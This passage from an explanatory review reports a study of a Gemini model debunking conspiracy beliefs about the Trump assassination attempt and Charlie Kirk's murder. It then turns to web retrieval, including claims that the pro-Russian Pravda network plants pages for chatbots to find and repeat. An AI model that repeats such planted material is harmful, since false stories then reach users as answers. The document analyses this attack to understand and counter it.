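All this debunking concerned theories that people had been rebutting for years. After a sudden event, a model has no such rebuttals to draw on, because its training text ends before the event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested two such cases within days of the events, the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

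Participants who held a conspiratorial view of the event described that view and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Half then talked to a Gemini model instructed to persuade them otherwise. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts, and the rest debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The analysis covered 472 believers in the Trump study and 1,042 in the Kirk study.

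The debunking conversation lowered belief more than the debate about pets did, by 7.0 points in the Trump study and 7.5 in the Kirk study. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. These effects are smaller than the 12-point drops with GPT-4o, but the participants and theories also differed, so the lack of training text may not be the reason.

The model's arguments varied with how much was known about each attack. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. In those conversations, the model relied less on facts and logic than it had when debunking classic conspiracy theories, and more on the point that missing information is not evidence of a plot. It also asked more questions and urged people to check reliable sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model argued about that case much as it had about older theories.

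These methods made people less confident that there was a plot without necessarily making them trust the official account. Trust in that account did not rise in the Trump study, where investigators had hardly any explanation to offer. In the Kirk study, it rose by 5.1 points compared with the pet debate, but the difference from the list of facts was not significant.

Costello and colleagues also report that in 34 conversations the model gave participants the false answer that nobody had murdered Kirk, an error that might be expected from an outdated model. Firm denials of a real event, made because the training text ends too early, could easily feed suspicion of a cover-up. The researchers kept these conversations in their main analysis, and leaving them out did not substantively change the immediate results.

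Evidence of a longer effect is mixed. Two months after the Trump study, participants given the debunking conversation were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk study, the conversation had no detectable effect on conspiratorial beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan.

The model in both studies was instructed to debunk conspiracy theories. The weaker rebuttals about Trump in *Just Asking Questions* suggest that a chatbot without such instructions may do worse on recent events.

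### Pages fetched from the web

Retrieval can correct an outdated model, since a search would have found the news of Kirk's death at once. But it can also bring back the kind of material that a corpus filter removed, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were able to use such material.

Results therefore depend on what the search finds and how the model uses it. Perplexity performed best in the November 2024 audit. Copilot also ran on a search engine, but FitzGerald and colleagues cite another study in which its answers about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election varied greatly across five languages, with errors ranging from small inaccuracies to completely false information. Grok displayed posts by X users next to its answers, so people who asked about a rumour could be shown the posts spreading it.

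Because chatbots search the web, people can publish pages for them to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, claims that a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has spread false stories this way and that chatbots repeat them. Academic critics reply that gaps in the available sources explain much of this repetition. Reputable outlets rarely write about an obscure rumour, so a search for its exact wording may return only the pages that spread it.

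Both explanations can be true, because planted pages are most likely to reach a chatbot when no reputable pages compete with them, but they imply different things about how often users will see the false stories. If the critics are right, a tester who asks about obscure rumours in the network's own words will find many failures, while one who asks a general question about the war in Ukraine will mostly get reputable sources. If planted pages can also crowd out good ones, the general question should produce failures too. A useful test would ask the same chatbots both kinds of question and record which pages each answer relied on.

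The remedies also differ. An operator can block a known network from its search results, though the network can move to new addresses. Blocking does not fill a gap in reliable information, so someone has to publish an accurate page about the rumour, or the chatbot has to tell the user that it found no reliable source.
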